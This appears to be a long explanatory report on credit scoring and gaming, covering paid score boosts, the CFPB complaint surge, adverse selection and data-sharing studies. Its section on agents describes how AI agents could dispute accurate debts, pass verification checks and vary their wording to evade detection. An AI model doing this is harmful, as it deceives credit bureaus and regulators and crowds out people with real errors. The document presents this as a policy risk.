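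Suppose an old rented account adds 30 points to a credit score and deleting a late payment adds 10. If the account costs $600, or $20 per point, nobody would pay more than $200 for the deletion. Sommer and colleagues prove that the price of each feature is proportional to its weight in the rule. If a scoring company halves the weight on rented accounts and nothing else changes, each account sells for half as much, so an applicant can buy two for $600 and still gain 30 points.

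The price per point depends on how far applicants fall short of the lender's cut-off and how much they can spend. Suppose four applicants can each spend $600. One exactly meets the cut-off, and the others are 10, 20 and 30 points below it. The sellers earn most by charging $20 a point, which everyone can afford. The lender then raises the cut-off by 10 points. If the price stayed at $20, the weakest applicant would drop out and the sellers would take $1,200. The sellers can instead cut the price to $15, sell to all four and take $1,500.

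| Points below the old cut-off | Payment before the rise, at $20 a point | Payment after the rise, at $15 a point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $150 |
| 10 | $200 | $300 |
| 20 | $400 | $450 |
| 30 | $600 | $600 |

In the earlier worked example, where each unit always cost 4, a higher cut-off kept out every unqualified applicant. Here, lower prices mean the same applicants get in despite the higher cut-off. Raising it only makes the applicants pay more in total, including the one who already qualified. Sommer and colleagues found that when budgets are equal, usually more than 95% of applicants below the cut-off buy their way over it.

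Unequal budgets change this. If the applicant who met the old cut-off can spend $3,000, the sellers earn the most by charging $300 a point after the cut-off rises, and nobody else can afford to buy. The lender then accepts only the qualified applicant, but only because she has the largest budget. If the applicant who was 10 points below the old cut-off has the $3,000 instead, the sellers charge $150 a point and the lender accepts only him.

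A lender that cares only about accuracy may therefore favour richer applicants without seeing their budgets. In one of the paper's examples, qualified people have five times as much to spend as unqualified people. A rule based on a feature unrelated to quality is right 96% of the time, because it is too expensive for unqualified people to meet. A rule based on a highly informative feature is right only 29% of the time, because almost everyone can afford to meet it.

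### How well the model fits credit repair

The model describes demand quite well. Companies began selling old accounts because these raised credit scores, and sellers generally charge more for older accounts with higher limits. Sommer and colleagues also assume unlimited supply and no production costs, which is roughly true of dispute letters. This has become truer since 2023, and complaints about credit reports have surged over the same period. Rented accounts are scarcer, since a card can have only a limited number of authorised users and the issuer can close it.

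The credit repair market fits the model's assumptions about competition less well. The model assumes that each feature's seller faces no direct rival and that sellers of different features don't undercut each other. But more than a hundred brokers sell rented accounts, if SentiLink's count is right, and anyone can start a credit clinic with very little money. Competition should therefore push prices towards the cost of supply, making gaming cheaper than the model predicts and giving buyers less reason to stop at the cut-off.

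The model also assumes that everyone knows the rule and that buyers get what they pay for. But FICO keeps its formula secret, a dispute can fail because the creditor confirms the entry on time, and Credit-Rite's customers often got nothing. In 2020 the FTC took action against BoostMyScore, a seller of rented accounts, accusing it of charging illegal advance fees and exaggerating the results. When buyers can't judge a service, its price may depend more on the seller's promises than on the feature's weight in the score.

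Budgets probably matter in both the model and the real market. Many people who need credit urgently can't afford $2,000 for a rented account, so those who rent one may be better off than others with the same score. If so, they may also be somewhat more likely to repay, and rented accounts would mislead lenders less than the simulated score gains suggest. No published study appears to have tracked how many people who rented accounts repaid their loans.

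## What happened when AI tools reached credit-report disputes?

Credit repair companies traditionally sent their clients' disputes to the credit bureaus by post. Americans can also complain about a credit bureau through a free website that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) runs. The CFPB forwards each complaint to the credit bureau, which has 15 days to respond, or 60 if it asks for more time. The credit bureau then reports whether it gave relief, such as changing an entry in a credit file, or only an explanation.

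Filing a complaint with the CFPB takes a few minutes, and until August 2026 the agency published the text of complaints if their writers agreed. Its complaint portal is therefore the closest thing to a live record of what happens when it becomes very easy to challenge the facts a decision rule uses.

### How many complaints there were

The 2025 figures below come from the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), and the others from that report and earlier CFPB figures.

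| Year | All complaints | About credit reporting | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 | Just over 150,000 | 43% |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 | 1.3 million | 79% |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 | 2.7 million | 85% |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 | 5.8 million | 88% |

Complaints about credit reporting rose almost 40-fold in six years, while other complaints rose about fourfold. Financial hardship or greater awareness of the complaint portal would probably have raised both, so most of the surge seems to have a cause specific to credit reports.

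Other counts for 2025 are lower. A CFPB press release gives "more than five million" credit-reporting complaints, but its claim of a 3,700% increase since 2019 is correct only if the total is the full 5.8 million. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), a consumer group, found 4,958,228 in the CFPB's public database. The database leaves out complaints that the CFPB didn't send to a company and those that companies returned because they suspected fraud or an unauthorised third party. Together these total about a million, more than enough to explain the difference between the database count and 5.8 million.

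The 5.8 million complaints came from far fewer people. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) explains that since 2017 a person has been able to complain about up to four companies in one session, with each company counted as a separate complaint. Someone who complains about the same error at Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the three national credit bureaus, therefore adds three to the total. If everyone did this once, 5.8 million complaints would come from fewer than two million people.

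Credit-reporting complaints kept rising into 2026. They went from about 70,000 in January 2023 to more than 460,000 in October 2025, according to Mondaq, and the blog Frank on Fraud reported a record 520,000 for January 2026. American Default's *Legal Filings*, a tally of CFPB data by a little-known website, lists 662,917 complaints of all kinds in May.

### How much of the surge came from AI

In its June 2026 press release, the CFPB blamed credit repair companies that used the portal as a business tool, social media influencers who urged followers to complain, new businesses that disputed accurate entries to raise people's scores, and AI tools that may act as a person's agent. It didn't estimate how much each of these overlapping causes had contributed.

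AI can't have started the surge, because total complaints almost tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a statistical method to look for later signs of AI in 687,241 complaints. They estimated that language models had written or substantially changed 15.3% of the text by August 2023 and 17.7% by August 2024. In complaints from before ChatGPT's release, the method wrongly attributed about 1.5% of the text to AI.

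From these figures, AI appears to explain at most 37% of the increase in complaints in 2024. If 17.7% of that year's 3.2 million complaints involved AI writing, that is about 560,000 complaints, compared with a total increase of 1.5 million. The 37% limit assumes that none of the 560,000 would have been filed without AI and that nobody used it in 2023.

The limit isn't firm. Liang and colleagues note that newer models may be harder to detect, which could explain why the share's growth slowed. A chatbot can also persuade someone to complain without writing the complaint. And the estimates end in August 2024, before the number of complaints doubled again.

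In *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2023) applied a stricter test to more than 1.1 million complaints, counting only those that commercial detection software rated at least 99% likely to involve AI. The share of flagged complaints rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT's release to 9.8% in March 2024. At first it grew fastest in areas where many people had limited English.

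Companies gave relief in 49.3% of the complaints that probably involved AI and 39.9% of those that probably didn't. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for more than 200 types of problem. People who use AI may differ in other ways, so the researchers also estimated the effect of AI using local internet access and English proficiency, and ran controlled experiments. Both approaches supported the view that clearer writing makes relief more likely. This matters for people who have a real error but struggle to explain it in English, though the study couldn't check which complaints were true.

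### What thousands of identical complaints show

Many complainants copied someone else's text. For *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database*, the blog Frank on Fraud used Anthropic's model Claude Fable to analyze 3.8 million published complaint narratives. In 2025, 59.3% of the narratives matched another one word for word, up from 3.2% in 2015. 204 templates, each used at least 1,000 times, accounted for 886,847 complaints, or about a quarter of all the narratives.

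The most common template, a privacy notice, appeared 93,287 times, and 30,110 copies contain the same grammatical mistake. It spread through TikTok videos, and sellers on Etsy and Gumroad included it in $5 to $15 packages. Another popular text invoked a rule that requires credit bureaus to quickly block entries caused by identity theft. Anyone who used it to remove their own debts was making a false statement, which goes beyond lawful gaming.

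The 59.3% figure probably overstates how many people used a template. Someone who complains about all three credit bureaus in one session can produce three identical narratives without copying from anyone. The CFPB introduced that option in 2017, so these repeated narratives may also account for some of the increase since 2015. Frank on Fraud doesn't mention adjusting for them. The finding about the 204 templates is stronger, because one person's complaints can't explain a text that appears 1,000 times.

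The narratives also cover only part of the surge, because most complaints in 2025 had no published text to compare. Frank on Fraud counted about 724,000 matching narratives that year, which implies about 1.2 million published narratives in total. The public database has almost five million complaints about credit reporting alone for the same year.

Identical text is evidence that people copied a complaint, not that AI wrote it, because a language model asked for a fresh complaint each time would seldom produce the same one twice. Some copied text may still have started with AI. One complaint from February 2024 begins "In the quiet humdrum of everyday life" and compares identity theft to a thief in the night. It may well have come from a chatbot, but the next 5,097 people to use it only needed to paste it. Copying also doesn't make a complaint false, since government agencies publish sample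 dispute letters for people who don't know what to write.

Frank on Fraud also reports that templated complaints won non-monetary relief 45.8% of the time, against 20.6% overall, and concludes that templates work. But the comparison mixes different kinds of complaint. In 2025, companies gave non-monetary relief in 40% of credit-reporting complaints and only 5% of those about checking and savings accounts. If every templated complaint were about a credit report, and the others were split equally between credit reports and checking and savings accounts, templated complaints would win relief 40% of the time and the others 22.5%, even if the template made no difference. Relief rates also changed a lot over the years the analysis covers.

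### Errors and poor investigations

The National Consumer Law Center rejects the claim that credit repair and bots caused most of the surge. It points out that the one-in-five error rate in the Federal Trade Commission's study amounts to more than 40 million Americans, and that later Consumer Reports surveys gave similar results. If only 5% of those Americans complained about all three credit bureaus, that would produce six million complaints, slightly more than the 2025 total.

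This shows that real errors could account for all the complaints, but it doesn't explain why complaints rose almost 40-fold while the error rate seems to have been fairly stable. People must have become much more willing or able to complain. Social media and AI tools could have had that effect on people with real errors as well as on those trying to erase true debts, so the two sides' explanations are more compatible than either side suggests.

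The Center also cites the CFPB's finding that companies flagged only about 3% of credit-reporting complaints in 2024 as possibly coming from unauthorised third parties. That figure isn't a reliable measure of credit repair activity. Companies can miss complaints that a credit repair firm files in its client's name, and the CFPB has criticised the credit bureaus for treating genuine complaints as third-party ones on speculative grounds.

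The 2025 counts depend heavily on how companies label the complaints they return. Companies returned 63,200 complaints because of an unauthorised third party and 469,800 because of suspected fraud. A single credit bureau, which the CFPB doesn't name, made more than 90% of the fraud returns. If the fraud were spread evenly, the other two bureaus would have reported far more of it.

There is good evidence that investigations were poor. ProPublica reported that TransUnion had 171 workers handling disputes about 38 million items in 2021. If each worked 2,000 hours that year, they had about 32 seconds per item, unless software handled most of them. The company says it has since hired more people but won't say how many. The CFPB also found that the credit bureaus sent some of their own replies more than 1,000 times with almost identical wording.

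### Why relief fell at two of the three credit bureaus

ProPublica found that Experian gave relief in nearly 20% of complaints in 2024 and in less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate began to fall in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. Equifax's relief mostly kept up with the number of complaints.

This collapse isn't visible in the CFPB's totals. The three credit bureaus together closed 2.1 million complaints with relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million the year before. Experian could have closed very few of the 2025 complaints, so Equifax and TransUnion closed almost all of them.

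Experian and TransUnion blame illegitimate complaints, many of them from credit repair companies. TransUnion says it now sends third-party complaints without enough documentation to an internal channel, where the public can't see the results. But all three credit bureaus faced the surge in complaints, and they probably received a similar mix because people can complain about all three at once. The surge alone therefore doesn't explain why Experian almost stopped granting relief and Equifax didn't.

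The most obvious difference is legal pressure. In January 2025, Equifax agreed to pay $15 million and reform its dispute process under a CFPB order. The new administration took office days later, froze investigations and dropped a lawsuit against TransUnion, but the agency's case against Experian remained active. The timing suggests that weaker enforcement was a major reason for the fall in relief, although the Equifax order didn't specifically mention complaints made through the portal.

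Some of the difference may also come from labelling, since the CFPB later said that companies had used different definitions of non-monetary relief. A high relief rate doesn't show that a credit bureau is deciding correctly, because Equifax may have removed many true entries along with the false ones. A bureau that can't cheaply tell them apart may end up accepting most complaints, which hides some of borrowers' bad records from lenders, or refusing most of them, which leaves people with real errors without help.

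An accountant in Colorado was one of the people refused. Her credit score fell by about 85 points because of her former husband's $240,000 student loan. She disputed the debt twice with the credit bureaus, then complained to the CFPB. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt, without addressing her documents. When she tried again by certified mail, enclosing a letter from the loan's account manager, TransUnion replied by postcard that it didn't believe the request came from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026.

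Complaints like hers can fail even if their number stays the same. Suppose a credit bureau has enough staff to investigate 1,000 complaints a month properly, and 500 of the 1,000 it receives concern real errors. Copied complaints then raise the total to 5,000. If the staff can't tell which complaints concern real errors and choose 1,000 at random, they will investigate only about 100 of the 500 real errors. The bureau could hire more investigators, but it has little commercial reason to, because consumers can't take their files elsewhere.

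### How the CFPB tightened the portal

On January 27, 2026, the credit bureaus' trade association asked the CFPB to make it harder to file complaints. It proposed a notice telling people to contact the credit bureau first, phone verification, and limits on how many complaints could come from one internet address or phone number. American Banker's *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes* reports a consumer advocate's objection that limits per internet address would hurt people who complain from a library computer.

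The CFPB added three pages of warnings on February 4. It told people to wait 45 days after disputing a credit report with the credit bureau before complaining about it. The wait allows 30 days for the investigation and another 15 for new evidence. People also had to attest that their complaint was true and that they had waited. Money reports that everyone saw the warnings, including people complaining about other financial products.

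The National Consumer Law Center argues that no law requires people to dispute an entry before complaining to the CFPB. It also notes that 30% of credit-reporting complaints in 2024 were about improper use of a report, which the dispute process isn't designed to fix. Some of these complaints may have copied the privacy notice from TikTok, but others would have come from people with nowhere else to complain.

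The warnings didn't stop the rise. If credit reporting made up 88% of complaints in May, as it did in 2025, American Default's figure works out to about 583,000 credit-reporting complaints that month, more than the record set in January. Complaints might have risen even faster without the warnings. But the warnings could also have increased the share of complaints that are false, because a legal warning may deter a person with a real error, while a company filing hundreds of complaints can click through it.

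The CFPB announced further changes on June 24, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog. People who create an online account now have to verify an email address and a mobile phone number. Third parties have to disclose their involvement, and the CFPB plans to check addresses. It also issued guidance to make companies use the same definition of relief.

In June the CFPB was still exploring whether to let credit bureaus return complaints from people who hadn't disputed the entry first. The effect would depend heavily on the bureaus' records. Between January 2024 and June 2025, around 90% of people complaining about errors or investigations said they had already disputed the problem. Experian confirmed a previous dispute in around 90% of cases or more, but Equifax did so in only about 37% and TransUnion in about 30%. On those figures, TransUnion could return about 70% of such complaints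 and Experian hardly any, even though similar shares of people complaining about each bureau said they had disputed the problem first.

The CFPB stopped publishing complaint narratives on August 14 (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB ends publication of consumer complaint narratives and data visualizations*, 2026). It said the narratives were unverified, one-sided and unrepresentative, and needlessly harmed companies' reputations. It moved the old ones to an online reading room and still accepts and forwards complaints. Jacobs writes in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers* (2026) that the narratives had helped reporters and investigators spot wider problems. No further major changes appear to have occurred by early December.

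### What agents could do that templates can't

The surge shows how people respond when complaining takes very little effort, but there is little evidence that autonomous agents caused it. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 cases in 11 countries in which officials or other credible sources blamed AI for a surge in demand on a public service. In almost all cases, people used language models to write text and did the rest by hand. The researchers found no clear sign yet of agents navigating the websites on their own, and they stress that their data can't show how much of any surge AI caused.

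Agents can't make dispute letters much cheaper, since a template already costs $15 or less and many are free on TikTok. They could save people much more time on the rest of the process. An agent could read a credit file, choose which entries to dispute, wait 45 days, complain to the CFPB and answer the credit bureau's reply. It could do this whether the disputed entry is an error or a debt the person really owes. With the user's permission and access to their email and phone, an agent might also pass the new verification checks.

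Complaints written by agents would also be harder to recognise. Credit bureaus can treat copied text as an easy, if crude, reason to suspect a complaint, as they did with the credit clinics' letters. But an agent can word the same false claim differently for every user. If people switched from templates to agents, the share of identical complaints would fall even if the number of false ones rose.

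Researchers outside the CFPB would now struggle to detect such a change. Liang and colleagues, Shin and colleagues, and Frank on Fraud all relied on published narratives. Researchers can still study the old narratives, but these end just as personal agents such as Meta's Muse were becoming available.

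## Who pays when lenders can no longer tell borrowers apart?

When disputes erase true late payments and rented accounts fill out thin files, borrowers with very different chances of repaying can end up with the same credit record. A lender then has to offer them all the same terms. Who pays for this depends mostly on whether the safer borrowers stay.

### A market with two kinds of borrower

Suppose 1,000 people each want to borrow $1,000 for a year. Of these, 800 are safe, with a 5% chance of default, and 200 are risky, with a 20% chance. Lenders pay nothing for their funds, recover nothing after a default, and compete until they just break even. If the chance of default is p, the break-even interest rate is p/(1 − p), because the interest from borrowers who repay covers the losses on those who don't.

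Lenders that can tell borrowers apart charge safe ones 5.3% and risky ones 25%. Lenders that can't charge everyone 8.7%, based on the average default chance of 8%. Interest on a $1,000 loan then rises from $53 to $87 for safe borrowers and falls from $250 to $87 for risky ones. After allowing for defaults, safe borrowers as a group pay about $26,000 more, and risky borrowers pay about $26,000 less.

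Pooling does more damage if safe borrowers can manage without a loan. Suppose they refuse to pay more than 8%. At 8.7% they all leave, only risky borrowers remain, and the rate rises to 25%. The risky borrowers gain nothing, because they would pay the same rate if lenders could identify them. The safe borrowers lose loans that were worth up to 8% to them and would have cost lenders only 5.3%. This is the same adverse-selection unravelling as in the earlier insurance example. The classic account is George Akerlof's 1970 article on used cars, in which buyers can't spot the bad cars (the "lemons"), so owners of good cars won't sell at the price buyers offer.

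The market can absorb some gaming before this happens. The table shows what lenders charge as more risky borrowers manage to pass as safe.

| Risky borrowers who pass as safe | Rate with a clean record | Rate with a bad record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3% | 25% |
| 50 | 6.3% | 25% |
| 100 | 7.1% | 25% |
| 150 | Just under 8% | 25% |
| 200 | 25%, after safe borrowers leave | – |

Cleaning up a bad record saves a risky borrower a lot of money until about 150 people have done it. Once a few more do it, the safe borrowers leave and the risky borrowers no longer save anything. Lenders would see the rate rise slowly for some time and then jump.

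### Why a lender may refuse people instead of charging more

A lender with too many applicants might not raise its interest rate, though a seller in most markets would raise its price. Stiglitz and Weiss (1981) explained why in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information*. A higher rate can drive away the safest borrowers and encourage the others to take bigger risks, so beyond some point, raising the rate reduces what the lender earns.

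Suppose safe borrowers will pay up to 10% and risky ones up to 25%. At 10%, everyone borrows and lenders make $12 per loan. At 12%, only risky borrowers remain and lenders lose $104 per loan. Even at 25%, they would only break even. If lenders can fund only 700 loans, they will keep the rate at 10% and turn away 300 applicants whose records look the same as those of the people they accept. Offering to pay 12% won't help a rejected applicant, because only a risky borrower would make that offer.

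Stiglitz (1995), in *A Unifying Theory of Credit and Equity Rationing*, notes that later researchers removed the credit rationing from the 1981 model by letting entrepreneurs raise money from shareholders instead of lenders. People who need a car loan generally don't have that option.

### What stops a full collapse

Real borrowers differ in the highest interest rate they will accept. Suppose half of the safe borrowers will pay up to 8% and the other half up to 15%. The 400 with the lower limit leave when the rate reaches 8.7%. The average chance of default among the remaining 600 people is 10%, so the rate rises to 11.1% and stays there. The safe borrowers who stayed pay about twice what they would if lenders could identify them.

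Lenders also have information that gaming doesn't affect. A bank can see its own customers' accounts, ask for collateral or start with a small loan. A lender that can no longer rely on one feature can give more weight to others, though these may be less accurate or less fair.

A market that has partly unravelled may look healthy, because the people it excludes don't appear in its default figures. Blattner, Hartwig and Nelson (2022), in *Information Design in Consumer Credit Markets*, estimate that more than 30 million American adults don't use consumer credit. In their model, lending to the vast majority of these people would be worthwhile, but their credit histories pool them with riskier people, so the rates they face are too high. They also estimate that American credit reports close about two-thirds of the welfare gap between a market in which lenders have no reports and one in which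 they know everything.

Other models suggest that less is at stake. Athreya, Tam and Young, in *A Quantitative Theory of Information and Unsecured Credit*, find that better information for lenders brings gains that are "positive but small". The two results don't necessarily conflict, since recovering two-thirds of a loss brings only a small gain if the loss itself is small.

### What happened when Chile deleted defaults

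In February 2012, Chile's Congress ordered credit bureaus to stop reporting the defaults of people whose overdue debts were below 2.5 million pesos (about $5,000) at the end of 2011. This cleared the records of about 2.8 million people, 21% of the adult population. Banks could still see defaults on bank loans through their regulator, but they could no longer see bounced cheques or unpaid department store cards and utility bills.

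*The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, 2019) studied the law's effect on bank lending. Borrowing by people with defaults rose 46% relative to borrowing by people without them. Part of that difference arose because people without defaults borrowed less, so the comparison makes the law look more successful than it was.

To separate the gains from the losses, the researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict defaults on bank debt with and without the deleted records. They then compared people whose predicted risk changed by at least 15% with those whose predicted risk hardly changed.

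| | People who looked safer | People who looked riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 608,000 | 2.1 million |
| Change in predicted default | −29% | +22% |
| Change in new borrowing | +11.8% | −6.4% |
| Total change over six months | About +$20 million | About −$60 million |

The average winner gained slightly more than the average loser lost, but there were more than three times as many losers. Total borrowing by the two groups fell by 3.5%.

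The losers were mostly poorer people with clean records who otherwise resembled defaulters. A clean record probably matters most to people who have little other evidence that they will repay. Among the tenth of borrowers whose predicted risk rose most, only about a quarter came from better-off backgrounds, compared with more than 60% of those whose predicted risk rose only slightly. In an earlier draft, Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018) estimated that borrowing fell 4.2% among lower-income people.

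As the theory predicts, interest rates on small consumer loans rose. The median rate went from 26% to about 31%, and was close to 35% a year after the change. Rates on large loans didn't change, so a general rise in the cost of credit is an unlikely explanation. The researchers couldn't see the rates individual borrowers paid.

These estimates assume that the law had no effect on people whose predicted risk barely changed. The researchers tested this by comparing people just below the 2.5 million peso limit, whose records disappeared, with people just above it, whose records didn't. Among those whose predicted risk barely changed, borrowing was the same on both sides of the limit. Department store lending also showed no visible jump, so people who borrowed less from banks don't seem to have switched to store cards.

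### Whether Chile was worse off

A fall in borrowing can still be a gain overall if the people who got new loans valued them more than others valued the loans they gave up. Liberman and colleagues used a model to estimate the overall effect. In its basic version, lenders compete until their rates equal their average costs, demand and costs are linear, and new defaults within six months represent the whole cost of lending. Under these assumptions, the deletion increased losses from adverse selection by 66%. They fell by 73% in the market for riskier borrowers but more than doubled in the much larger market for safer ones.

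The result holds if lenders charge everyone the same percentage above cost. It disappears if they charge safer borrowers a large mark-up and riskier borrowers a much larger one, because riskier borrowers who pay that much must value credit highly. For example, the gains and losses cancel out if the mark-up is 50% for safer borrowers and 100% for riskier ones. Mark-ups this large are possible, since actual interest rates in Chile were far higher than the default costs in the model, although those rates also have to cover the cost of funds and staff.

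The evidence of adverse selection is fairly weak. The model depends on average default rates rising among safer borrowers as some of them leave, and falling among riskier borrowers as more of them borrow. Both estimates have the predicted sign, but neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. The fall in borrowing is therefore better established than the 66% figure.

The model also leaves out the benefits that a clean record brings outside the credit market and the value that a second chance has for someone who might default in future. The researchers present their estimate as the cost of providing those benefits.

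### Why constant gaming could be worse

Chile's deletion was a one-time measure that covered only existing defaults. Bureaus recorded new defaults as usual, and after three years the number of people with a recorded default had almost returned to its earlier level. The study therefore measures what happens when lenders lose information, but not whether people repay less because they expect their records to be deleted. Congress had passed a similar law in 2002, so some borrowers may already have expected another one.

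If people could have an agent remove bad entries whenever they liked, lenders' information might never recover. Borrowers would also have less reason to avoid defaulting. The Chilean law cleared everyone below a fixed limit, whereas agents would clean the records of people with the most to gain or the best agents. Lenders in Chile also knew when the deletion happened and which kinds of record it covered, but lenders facing gradual gaming might notice it only after losses began to rise.

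Liberman and colleagues also simulated a broader deletion, in which banks lost their records of defaults on bank loans as well. Borrowing fell by 18% among people who then looked riskier and rose by 25% among people who then looked safer, and the total loss was about twice as large. The simulation assumes that borrowing responds to predicted risk as it did in 2012, which is less certain for such a large change.

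### When forgetting helps

An old default can keep someone out of the market even if they have since become a good borrower, because nobody will lend them the money they need to prove it. If people's risk changes over time, erasing old defaults gives some of them a chance to build a better record. Blattner and colleagues estimate that erasing defaults sooner would cause some unravelling in the United States but would help people who are now shut out. Their preliminary results suggest substantial gains for people with no credit history or with old defaults, and only modest losses for the market as a whole.

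American law already requires credit bureaus to remove bankruptcies after ten years. *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market* (Musto, 2004) found that this removal made people's credit scores jump and let them get more bank cards with higher total limits. But they later had lower scores and missed more payments than their full records would have predicted, so the bankruptcies were still useful for predicting repayment after ten years.

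Clearing people's credit records has had mixed effects on employment. In *Bad Credit, No Problem*, Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that removing bankruptcies from Americans' records raised their credit limits a great deal but had no effect on their jobs or earnings. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Credit Market Information*, Bos and Liberman found that Swedes whose defaults disappeared sooner were more likely to have a job and earned more. They point out that the harm a recorded default does to employment may also give people a reason to repay.

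The closest American parallel to the Chilean law came in July 2017. After a legal settlement about accuracy, the three national credit bureaus removed all civil court judgments and about half of all tax liens (government claims over unpaid tax) from people's files. Fulford and Nagypál (2020), in *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, studied people with scores of 700 or below, 11.8% of whom had such a record. Losing the record made people 2.3 percentage points more likely to have a credit card and 1.3 points more likely to have a car loan. It also raised their existing credit limits by 7.9% and their card debt by 14.7%.

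As in Chile, the change also hurt some people who had no such record. A clean file had set them apart most clearly in states and credit-score bands where judgments and liens were common. Credit shifted from those states and bands to ones where such records were rare. Fulford and Nagypál compare this with laws that stop employers asking about criminal convictions, which can make employers warier of young, low-skilled men, including those who have never been convicted.

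Unlike in Chile, total lending didn't change much. In another version of the American study, people whose records were deleted gained less, but low-scoring consumers as a group ended up with more credit. Much of the difference from Chile is probably because the American deletion was much smaller, affecting about 6% of all credit files, and lenders could still see late payments and bankruptcies. Sweden also had better results than Chile. Fulford and Nagypál cite research by Bos and Nakamura, who found that when Sweden began deleting some records sooner, lenders became stricter with people at any given score, but access to credit increased overall.

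Hiding bad entries on credit files doesn't always help even the people it is meant for. Guttman-Kenney's *Research Statement* (2025) describes "disaster flags", which lenders can use to mask bad entries on the files of people affected by hurricanes, wildfires and other disasters. About 68 million Americans had a flag between 2015 and 2024. Their credit scores rose temporarily, but they didn't get better access to credit. He also estimates that credit records would predict repayment less well the longer new defaults were masked.

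### Lenders that stopped sharing what they knew

Lenders can also lose information when other lenders stop sharing it. *Unraveling Information Sharing in Consumer Credit Markets* (Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad, 2025) found that lenders shared customers' actual monthly payments for 89% of American credit card accounts in late 2013, but for only 36% by the end of 2022. None of the six largest card lenders now shares this information. Two have not done so since at least 2012, and the other four stopped in 2014 and 2015.

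The change followed a product called Trended Data, which the credit bureaus began selling in 2013. Suppose two people each have a statement balance of $2,000. One pays the minimum and carries the rest as debt, so her lender earns interest. The other pays in full and spends another $2,000 the next month, so his lender earns fees from shops. A rival lender that sees only the balances can't tell them apart. Trended Data combined past balances with past payments to show who was spending and who was carrying debt. Rivals could buy it to target the most profitable customers.

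Better tools for analyzing shared data can lead lenders to share less of it, because the tools help rivals lure away their customers. For example, suppose a lender earns $300 a year from each customer, and sharing payment amounts is worth $5 a year per customer. If the data help rivals lure away one in every 100 customers, sharing costs the lender an average of $3 per customer, so it shares. If a better tool helps rivals lure away three in every 100, the cost rises to $9 and the lender stops sharing.

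The study provides several pieces of evidence for this explanation:

- Payment data made predictions of what a lender would earn from a customer's spending over ten years 31% more accurate, on a standard measure of how much variation a model explains. They made predictions of interest and fees, after losses on bad debts, only 4% more accurate.
- Customers of the lenders that stopped sharing spent 31% more than customers of those that carried on, after the researchers allowed for differences in credit scores.
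- When Trended Data arrived, people whose payments it fully revealed became about 13% more likely to open a new card than people whose payments it didn't reveal. The effect faded within two years, as lenders stopped sharing.
- Lenders kept sharing payment data on mortgages, car loans and personal loans, where most people simply pay the scheduled amount and the figure reveals little about future profits.

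The rules on access to shared data matter too. American lenders can buy the data without contributing any. British lenders have to share data to receive it, and they can't use it for marketing. Canada doesn't let lenders target individuals with card offers. Payment sharing continued in Britain and Canada after Trended Data arrived.

Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad doubt that American lenders stopped sharing payment data simply because they failed to coordinate. An industry body already exists to organise data sharing, and it hasn't been able to get lenders to share payment data again. Lenders with many profitable customers seem to do best by keeping this data private, whatever their rivals do, and those that still share it tend to have less to lose by doing so.

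About 165 million Americans now have a credit file that shows a balance but no payment figure for at least one card. According to calculations reported in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Your Credit Report Stopped Showing Your Card Payments*, the missing figures make credit scores less accurate, raise the price of loans and reduce how much people can borrow, including on car loans and mortgages.

The missing figure would also make some gaming easier to detect. A lender that sees only balances can't tell apart the two cardholders in the earlier example, who both showed 8% utilisation. A payment history would show that the woman who paid early cleared a similar amount every month, while the man who used a new loan had made one unusually large payment.

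Requiring lenders to share data might restore the information. Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad studied an earlier rule that forced the last few lenders withholding customers' credit limits to report them, starting in late 2011. People whose limits were much higher than their files had implied gained up to 22 credit-score points. They opened more cards with other lenders and fewer with the lender that had withheld their limit, which suggests that the rule increased competition.

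Requiring organisations to share data could also make them less willing to invest in collecting new data, a risk that FinDev Gateway's *How Can Data Sharing Help Improve Access to Credit* (2024) warns policymakers to consider. Lenders have to record card payments anyway to run the account, so the risk is greater for new kinds of evidence that they might gather because applicants' agents have made the old kinds unreliable.

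## What can applicants' agents do to insurance prices and claims?

An insurer takes many of its facts from the customer's answers, whereas a lender gets most of a borrower's record from a credit bureau. After setting a price, the insurer also makes a second decision when the customer files a claim. An agent can influence these decisions by collecting more quotes, changing the answers, working out how risky the customer is, or preparing the claim.

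### Picking the insurer that guessed lowest

Insurers never estimate a customer's claims perfectly, so a customer who accepts the lowest quote often picks an insurer that underestimated them. This is the winner's curse, a term three oil engineers coined in 1971 to explain why companies that won drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico earned so little from them.

The GIRO Working Party's *Winner's Curse* (2009), a paper by British actuaries, models what happens when customers take the lowest of several quotes. Each insurer aims to pay out 70% of its premiums in claims. Its quotes average 100, the right price, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 10. A customer who takes the lower of two quotes pays 94.39 on average, and one who takes the lowest of ten pays 84.57. With ten insurers, claims rise to 82.8% of premiums even though no insurer has changed how it prices.

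The actuaries also derived a formula that allows insurers to share some of their errors:

average discount = s × ξ × √(1 − ρ)

Here s is the standard deviation of each insurer's errors, and ρ is the correlation between any two insurers' errors. ξ is the average of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, where n is the number of quotes. It is 0.56 for two quotes and 1.54 for ten. The table shows the discount when s is 10%.

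| Quotes compared | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 11.6% | 8.2% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 15.4% | 10.9% | 7.7% |
| 30 | 20.4% | 14.4% | 10.2% |

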